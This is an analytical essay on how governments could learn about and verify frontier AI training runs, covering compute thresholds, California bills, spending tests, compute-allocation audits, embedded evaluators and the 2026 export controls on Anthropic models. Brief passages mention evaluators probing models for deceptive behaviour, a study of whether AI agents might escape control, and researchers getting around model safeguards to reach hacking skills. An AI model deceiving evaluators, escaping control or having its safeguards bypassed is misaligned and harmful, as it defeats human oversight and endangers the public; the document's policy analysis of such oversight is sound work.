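Tools such as a web browser can also let a model do more without further training. Epoch AI and its co-authors still want to keep compute thresholds because they expect new capabilities to keep appearing among the biggest spenders. They suggest combining the thresholds with tests of models or rules for whole companies.

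It also isn't always clear how to count the compute. If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the repeated work could be counted once or twice. If a model keeps learning from its users, its training may never end. A developer just below the threshold has a reason to choose whichever method gives the lowest total, and two American states might count compute differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for consistent standards that are hard to game and don't discourage safety work. For example, if safety training counts towards the total, a developer close to the threshold might do less of it.

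### How many models would a threshold catch?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed several compute thresholds. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2026 with the models that Epoch AI has identified:

| Threshold | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Models in Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 | 33 by mid-2025, plus up to 22 uncertain cases |
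| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 | Grok 3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 | None |

The forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP is plausible. The 33 models Epoch AI identified appeared over a little more than two years, starting with GPT-4, or about 1.2 a month. To reach the forecast 77 by the end of 2026, that rate would have had to double to about 2.4 a month. If all the uncertain cases are also above the threshold, the earlier rate was about two a month, and the total could reach 77 even if the rate slowed.

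The forecast of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP looks high, given that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below that level. But several models on Epoch AI's list have no numerical estimate, and developers may have trained others in secret. Nobody outside the companies can say how many models a 10²⁶ threshold would cover, and a reporting duty would help to establish the number.

Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects the number above 10²⁶ FLOP to grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. An agency could probably process a few hundred short notices, but it would struggle to examine that many models in detail.

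A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the workload steadier. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and expect it to catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker favours a similar threshold that follows the distribution of models released each year. She would also combine several measures into a risk index.

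The largest known training run is Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the factor-of-ten rule would set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But if a rival secretly trained a model with ten times as much compute, neither the regulator nor other developers would know that the threshold should have risen. Once it did rise, models such as GPT-5 would fall below it without having become any safer. A regulator could avoid some of this confusion by announcing a fixed threshold for each year.

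### California's $100 million test

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a 2024 bill, originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Critics objected that falling prices would eventually cause it to cover many ordinary companies, so legislators added a condition that the training compute also had to cost more than $100 million. The bill also required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year.

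A cost test has to specify which prices to use. In the earlier worked example, a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs $140 million at cloud prices, but a developer that owned its chips might put the amortised cost at about half that and claim an exemption. To avoid this, SB 1047 used average cloud prices at the start of training. Newer hardware would still have changed who was covered. If the same run cost $60 million on GB300 chips, it would have been exempt, and the developer could have increased it to nearly 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP before reaching the $100 million threshold.

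Beyond reporting, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and it would have let the attorney general sue those that failed to. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and later signed the narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

In his veto message, Newsom asked whether a law should depend on a model's cost and computation or on its actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as the best available way to reduce the burden of regulation. Without a threshold, a law requiring risk assessments might apply to every developer, including those whose models are far too weak to cause a disaster.

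### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models, using OpenAI's o1 as an example. A few weeks before legislators passed SB 1047, it was reasonable to expect the next frontier model to be much larger than GPT-4. But o1, released soon after the veto, improved mainly through reasoning training and longer thinking. A smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold.

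They offer sample wording for an entity-based trigger that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute. Including planned spending would give early notice, because a company could come under the rule before its first large training run.

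Some dangers have little to do with the size of a model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, employ someone who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models as a coordinated system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products change constantly and whose safety depends on how the whole business operates. Regulators can more easily assess a drug by itself, because the manufacturer's later decisions rarely change the risk of a pill already sold.

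An entity-based law also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. A covered company could report at regular intervals on its main projects and any dangerous abilities it had found, and report any major decision it made between those reports. Officials would hear about important experiments even if no single run was large.

The $1 billion figure fits the current frontier quite well. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and OpenAI about $9 billion, while MiniMax spent only $141 million in a year. If MiniMax doubled its spending every year, it would pass $1 billion in about three years. But the same test would probably have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it was already a leading developer with a total compute bill of $433 million.

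Companies might try to avoid reporting by dividing their research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example by asking who controls a group of banks. Such a split would also be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously, which is that a law covering only the biggest spenders would miss many of the risks if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models. They admit they have no very good answer, but they still think governments would need special rules for the largest developers.

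### SB 27 combines the two approaches

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced SB 27, which uses both spending and FLOP. It is only a bill, and its wording may change. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27*, its main provisions would apply to a developer that had:

- spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay
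- trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP

These developers would have to publish reports on how they divide their compute and what their models can do, along with staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. Officials would learn more about a whole training project from these reports and surveys than from a notice about one model.

But SB 27 goes far beyond reporting. From April 2027, it would limit the share of compute these companies could use for frontier research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to help develop later ones. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage or the length of the wait. From July 2027, a state office could impose other limits on the speed of AI progress.

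Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it because they hope it will slow development. They think the reports are only a small part of its effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses SB 27 but wouldn't have a year earlier, when he would have worried more about legislators implementing it badly or too aggressively. Someone who wants governments to know about training projects could support the bill's reporting duties but oppose its limits.

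The $1 billion trigger has a weakness that would matter even in a pure reporting law. According to Lifland and colleagues, it counts only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could fall below it by moving some of its work to smaller models. It could also let start-ups do research with its models and later benefit from the results. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer could match today's 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP a year from now, so the exemption for smaller models might become very valuable.

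### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes a similar combination for federal law. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation, and an agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also suggests adding a test of capabilities later, since dangerous models may eventually need less compute.

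In October, the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

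Sacks repeated the objection on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich laboratories can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than small firms. This is a version of the regulatory capture objection that established companies shape rules to hold back competitors.

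Sacks is right that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP alone would cover some start-ups. Epoch AI's list already includes models from two start-ups, Inflection and Mistral, trained with about that much compute. At the earlier example's prices, a run just above the threshold costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

He probably exaggerates the distance to the frontier, though. Grok 4, the largest training run on public record, used about 50 times the proposed threshold, and most Claude models released in 2026 used less than ten times the threshold. A 10²⁶ threshold would be easier on start-ups but would miss most of Anthropic's recent models.

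The reply to Sacks is that a company-size test can protect small firms whatever the FLOP threshold. California legislators included one in SB 53. An early California State Assembly analysis describes adding a $100 million revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law raised the amount to $500 million. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes the law's scope as clear and narrow, but says its definition of a frontier model could be better.

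Anthropic's framework already has a company-size test. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, says the draft bill translates the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the final bill keeps the size test, a start-up with $30 million in revenue and a $400 million research budget would be exempt even if it trained a very large model.

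Even with a size test, richer companies keep some advantage. If complying cost every covered company $10 million a year, it would take 1.7% of revenue from a company earning $600 million, but only about 0.015% from Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. The difference matters more under Anthropic's full proposal, which includes outside evaluations and a demanding security programme, than under a law that requires only short reports. Sacks's objection is therefore a better argument for keeping the duties light, or increasing them gradually with size, than for leaving governments uninformed.

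### Testing the triggers on three developers

Consider three invented companies:

- **The giant** spends $6 billion a year on AI research and earns $20 billion from AI. Its methods are efficient, and its largest run took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **The start-up** has made one large run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which cost $168 million at cloud prices. It spends $400 million a year on research and earns $30 million.
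- **The small firm** adapts an open model that another company trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It adds 10²² FLOP of training, at a cost of about $14,000, and earns $20 million.

| Test | Giant | Start-up | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Missed | Caught, with lighter duties because of its low revenue | Missed |
| SB 1047: above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Missed | Caught | Missed |
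| Anthropic: above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion in research | Caught | Missed | Missed |

The two Californian tests cover the start-up but not a larger company that spends fifteen times as much on research. The other two do the opposite. SB 27 would give the same results as Anthropic's test if the larger company spent at least $1 billion of its budget on models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

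The tests that now give the same result could give different ones later. With a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the giant could reproduce its best model with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two. If it kept all its runs that small, Anthropic's test would no longer cover it, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's would. A real giant would probably use most of the savings to build better models, but its research would be worth knowing about in either case.

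A reporting duty should probably cover any company that passes either a FLOP threshold or a research-spending threshold. For example, a rule for developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP or a research budget above $1 billion would cover both the giant and the start-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such either-or triggers as a possibility. Requiring both conditions makes more sense for expensive duties, where sparing small companies matters more.

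The extra burden on the start-up could be small. The Commerce Department's proposed reports would cost it the $83,000 a year estimated earlier, or about 0.05% of the price of its run. The giant would have to report on its research as a whole, because a notice about its largest run would leave out most of its work.

All of these spending and compute tests miss the small firm that adapts an open model. Its adaptation might be harmless or might remove the model's safeguards, and a regulator couldn't tell which from the firm's budget or FLOP. Lowering the threshold to 10²² FLOP would bring in thousands of ordinary projects that cost about as much as a used car. A government would do better to ask the open model's developer, before release, what other people could make the model do with a little more training.

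## Can a government check what it is told?

A government can check some of what a developer reports without entering the company. Accounts, chip sales, cloud contracts and power supplies show roughly how much compute a developer has. They don't show how the developer uses it, so a government needs access to the company's own records to confirm the size or date of a particular training run.

Developers' public statements are a poor substitute for those records. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims that 12 developers made in public documents. Outsiders could directly verify only 21% of the claims from the information released with them.

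### Evidence from outside the company

A company's auditors check that it spent the money it reports. Anthropic's filing contains audited accounts for 2025 but unaudited results for 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the filing doesn't show how much of the company's contracted computing capacity has arrived or is in use. Anthropic had also not filed the contracts by early November. Strauss and O'Reilly want the Securities and Exchange Commission to ask for more, and note that the agency already makes oil and gas producers report how much they produce and what each barrel costs.

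Spending totals can be hard to compare from year to year. Anthropic has mostly bought cloud services, which it records as an expense when the capacity becomes available. It now also leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and accounting rules treat those leases more like investments. An official comparing the 2026 compute bill with a later one could mistake the effect of these rules for a change in the company's activity.

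Chip sales show how much computing power exists. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if chips take three months to go into service, or about 12 million if they take six. The difference of 4 million is larger than OpenAI's and Anthropic's estimated fleets combined.

The companies that buy AI chips are also usually not the ones that develop AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a list of Nvidia's customers would consist mostly of cloud companies. Nvidia's annual report mentions that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from those customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that this is very likely OpenAI.

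Cloud contracts come closer to identifying the user. They name the customer, the capacity and the dates, and Anthropic typically signs them 12 to 18 months before it needs the chips. But honest analysts could still disagree about a developer's total. For example, Microsoft uses some chips to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and counting those chips as OpenAI's could increase OpenAI's fleet by up to a quarter.

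Buildings and power lines are the hardest evidence to hide. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and the press has widely reported that Amazon built the campus for Anthropic. A site's power supply limits how many chips can run there, but it doesn't show whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or sitting idle.

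### From power supply to compute bill

Officials can learn more by checking one kind of evidence against another. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and press reports put its cloud bill for that year at $16.3 billion. If both figures are right, the chips that 1.9 gigawatts can power should cost about $16.3 billion to rent.

The first step is to estimate how many chips the power can run. With its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much work. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could therefore run 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to do the work of 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales, which gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

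OpenAI didn't have all those chips for the whole year. It began 2025 with the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s. If the fleet grew at a steady rate, the average was:

(1.743 million − 0.386 million) ÷ ln(1.743 ÷ 0.386) ≈ 0.90 million

Multiplying by the 8,760 hours in a year and the earlier example's rent of $2 an hour gives the bill. The same calculation for Anthropic uses Epoch AI's estimates of its fleet:

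| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | 386,000 | 209,000 |
| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.19 million |
| Average during 2025 | 0.90 million | 0.56 million |
| Chip-hours | 7.9 billion | 4.9 billion |
| Calculated bill at $2 an hour | $15.8 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Reported bill | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |

For OpenAI, the calculated and reported bills differ by only 3%. The close match is partly luck, since a rent of $1.50 would give $11.8 billion and a rent of $2.50 would give $19.7 billion. Epoch AI worked backward from the reported bill and got 1.64 million chips, close to the 1.74 million calculated from power. But OpenAI supplied the power figure itself. A government could make the test stronger by getting that figure from the cloud companies or electricity suppliers.

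Anthropic's calculated bill is 45% higher than the reported one. The calculation relies on a power estimate from a leaked memo in which OpenAI guessed Anthropic's capacity, so the estimate may be wrong. Epoch AI suggests several other explanations, including that much of the capacity arrived late in the year and that Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper to rent. An official who found such a gap would have good reason to ask about it, but no proof that anyone had misreported.

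The method also can't detect a single training run. OpenAI seems to have rounded its power figures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so each could be wrong by up to 50 megawatts either way. At 1,450 watts each, the 32,000 chips in the earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would draw about 46 megawatts, which is less than the possible rounding error.

### Asking cloud companies about their customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer". In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying the same duty to companies that rent out computing power. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers and adjust it over time. Cloud companies would verify the identity of any customer above that threshold, keep records and report high-risk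 customers to the government.

A government could use such a scheme to find developers it had never heard of. It could also compare a developer's report with its supplier's. If a company reported a training run that used 32,000 chips for 90 days, its cloud provider should have billed it for at least 69 million chip-hours.

But one provider often sees only part of a project. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, so officials would have to add up several reports. Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, and no outside provider could confirm what they report about those chips. A provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer used them to compute.

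The legal basis for these duties in the United States is weak. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring identity checks on foreign customers and the reports that Biden's order called for, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order. Trump did not revoke an order he had signed in January 2021, which also called for the identity checks. Some authority for the checks therefore remains, but apparently no final rule puts them into effect.

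Even if the rule had been finished, it would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic, because they are American. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have gone further by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model. The EU's AI Act places its notification duty on the model's developer, not the cloud company.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

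None of this outside evidence shows how a developer divides its compute between research and customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers publish that division and let an auditor check it. They call the reports verified compute allocation disclosures. The process has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and who ran it. For research jobs, the log also records the code and data.
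2. The company converts the different chips to a common unit and classifies each job as capability research or something else, using both AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much of its compute is idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of its method and an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result:

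| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research, including training | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output later helps to train models | 2% |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If a company with Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill reported these shares, and each kind of work cost the same per chip-hour, officials would learn that the company had spent about $6.3 billion on capability research, including small experiments.

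Anthropic has already published something similar for a single week. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers compute allocation as one of three public measures of progress. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In Dean and Larsen's example, the "other research" category makes up almost the same share of all research.

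Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would have to establish two things. The compute they can see must match the published shares, and there must be no other compute that they can't see. Power figures, cloud contracts and chip counts help mainly with the second. If a company's logs covered chips drawing one gigawatt and its suppliers were delivering two, the auditor would know that something was missing from the logs.

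The company would also describe a random sample of the projects it had labelled as something other than capability research, so that readers could judge whether the labels were right. If 10% of the compute under those labels was mislabelled, a sample of 30 projects chosen in proportion to compute would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% was mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45%, and in either case a reader would still have to recognise the mistake from the description.

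Companies could misreport their figures, by accident or on purpose, and Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to enforce a slowdown. They think that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to mislead them. If that means 6% of all compute, it would come to about $590 million of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, enough for four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. So the disclosures would be good evidence about a research budget but could not replace a notice about a particular model.

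Dean and Larsen want the disclosures so that companies can prove they are slowing down, and the second half of their plan moves compute away from capability research. SB 27 would impose a similar limit by law. A government that only wanted to stay informed could adopt the reporting without the limits. The plan is new and untested, and in a blog post introducing it, Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

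### Why jobs are hard to classify

Much AI research has more than one purpose. A better test of whether a model follows instructions may reveal dangerous behaviour, but researchers can also use it to train a more useful model. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They accept that many cases would remain unclear.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three conditions for a workable definition. Limiting the work it covers should slow AI progress, companies should not be able to escape it by relabelling their projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet all three. But a limit on research would then also limit safety work and serving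 customers, so they prefer a narrower definition that errs on the side of counting too much but ignores jobs that use very little compute.

This difficulty matters most when a company has something to lose from how its work is classified. Under a limit on capability research, companies would have reason to dispute every borderline project. A law that only required reports could use plainer categories, such as training, experiments, serving customers and idle chips, and let companies flag uncertain cases.

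### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits after a model is finished may miss the most important events. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees during development.

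In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some facts about compute and training are too commercially sensitive to publish, so the company shows them to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. The same arrangement could work for training reports. An evaluator could compare a reported start date, chip count and FLOP total with the company's logs and tell the government whether they match, without making the figures public.

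METR's work shows that inside access can correct a company's public account. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave the figure with less certainty and acknowledged that it might exceed two. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

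Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could reveal that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. This safeguard helps readers, but a government checking a training report would need the redacted facts themselves.

OpenAI has a narrower arrangement, having signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo, for particular studies. Apollo is sending six people for four months, but it can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the studies but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

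SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, arguing that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic's employees and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The last point is the strongest, because bank supervisors get their access from the law, whereas METR's depends on Anthropic's consent. METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic in public is some evidence of independence, but a company that disliked such findings could choose a friendlier evaluator next time unless the law gave the evaluator a right of access.

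### What officials would need

Counting compute is easier than judging danger. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A count of chips and hours doesn't go out of date in the same way, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or soon.

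Checking a report still takes technical judgement. Suppose a developer reports a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and its logs show 138 million chip-hours, twice as many as in the earlier example. The report is correct if utilisation was 20% instead of 40%. An engineer would know that 20% is plausible for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning and would ask how much the run included. An official without that knowledge might accuse an honest company or accept any explanation.

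A checking office would therefore need machine-learning engineers to read training logs, data-centre specialists to turn power into chip counts, and accountants to compare contracts with bills. It would also need legal authority to obtain:

- cloud contracts and invoices, from both the developer and its suppliers
- chip counts and power use for each large site
- job logs for any run it chose to examine
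- interviews with the engineers responsible

Different public bodies may already hold some of this evidence. Financial regulators receive accounts, local authorities handle permits, and electricity companies handle power connections. Somebody has to combine these records before the government can use them to check what it is told.

The office could be small. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work. An annual study of the same depth for each of the 15 companies that the Commerce Department once expected to cover would take about nine full-time staff. Checking a short notice about a training run should take much less time than METR's study, which had to explain why Anthropic's models were improving faster.

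Testing the models themselves costs far more. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months for a programme that includes measuring what models can do, assessing their risks and investigating incidents. A government could begin by verifying who is training what, then pay for deeper tests if a report justified them.

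## What could go wrong when governments know more?

An office that can check developers' reports would hold information that rival companies and foreign governments want. Officials could let the information leak or use it against a company they dislike. They could also hide from the public how they use it.

### Leaks

The damage from a leak would depend on what officials had collected. A notice that a company will start a 10²⁶ FLOP run in March would give rivals a hint about its release schedule, but a training recipe would help them far more. If a leaked method doubled algorithmic efficiency, a rival could get the results of a $140 million run for $70 million and save money on every later run too.

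Anthropic's dealings with METR show how closely a developer guards this material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists what METR saw, including the training compute used in each subject area, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

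The public version therefore has large gaps. It leaves out METR's reasons for thinking that AI automation explains most of Anthropic's current speed, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but hasn't seen the unredacted report either. Companies hid much less in an earlier METR study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. METR's report on that study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about safety probably gives away less than evidence about how a company improves its models, and a detailed report on a training project would contain a lot of the second kind.

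Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic in November 2026 for the full METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

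Byrne argues that a good reason not to publish something may not justify withholding it from people who will keep it secret. That seems right in principle, since Anthropic had already shown the evidence to a private nonprofit. But the committee consists of eleven politicians, and Anthropic could reasonably doubt that they would keep a secret as well as a small team of evaluators.

Financial regulators deal with the same problem. Since 2012, most American firms that manage at least $150 million in hedge funds and other private funds have had to file a confidential report, Form PF, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The report includes details such as a fund's size and borrowing, which competitors could use to trade against it. The law protects these reports from public-records requests. The commission can share them with other agencies, and with Congress if Congress agrees to keep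 them confidential. The public sees only industry-wide statistics.

AI regulators could copy most of this, but the statistics would be harder to publish safely because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of private funds. If a regulator announced that three training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP were under way, a developer responsible for one of them would know that its rivals had the other two. Publishing the total six months late would make it less useful to competitors.

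A confidentiality law also doesn't stop thieves. In 2016, hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and stole companies' earnings announcements before their release, and traders used them to make illegal profits. The best protection is to collect less. Officials could keep only a developer's name and the expected size and dates of its training run, and read training logs on the company's premises when they needed to check a report. Anyone who stole the government's files would learn about the run but not how to copy it.

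### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the company shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone late that day.

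The government had a serious concern. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, another American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Users could then get at hacking skills such as finding unknown software flaws and writing attacks that exploit them. The letter relied on two legal powers:

- a 2018 law that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security
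- a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia

Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign military intelligence has a factual basis, given what these models can reportedly do. But it finds no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner regardless of country. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely doesn't count as an export. Congress is considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests the department may not have had this power in June.

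The department relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26, it let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Access returned on July 1. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic had added more safeguards by then.

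On this account the system worked, because officials learned of a danger and the company dealt with it in under three weeks. Other observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the two were fighting over the designation in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government hadn't published the order or its reasons, and that nobody knew why it had singled out Anthropic. It suggests that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, how to fix it and whether other models were likely to have the same problem.

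Outsiders still can't tell which account is right. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that distrusts the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate. A company in Anthropic's position can't tell how to avoid the same treatment next time. Anthropic's share-sale filing warns investors about political backlash.

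### Was this licensing?

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because government officials had asked it to, though they hadn't ordered it. The company had told the government which partners were taking part. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company didn't think such an arrangement should become the norm. By July 8, Axios was reporting that the administration had approved a broad launch.

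The federal framework for reviewing models was supposed to be voluntary. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's article for the Center for American Progress argues that several steps together created this system, though no single step did. The government now sets the standards, influences who gets a model early and decides when the public can have it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after a model's release.

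The word fits the two cases differently. Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign customers, and in practice the requirement stopped it from serving anyone. OpenAI received a request that it could legally have refused, but the letter sent to Anthropic two weeks earlier gave it good reason to comply.

Neither case began with a report on a training run. The officials who restricted Anthropic's models acted on a tip about products already in use, so they had the power to intervene without a system for keeping the government informed about training. Advance notice would let them intervene earlier. The June letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and a similar letter about an unfinished model could keep foreign researchers from working on it and delay the project.

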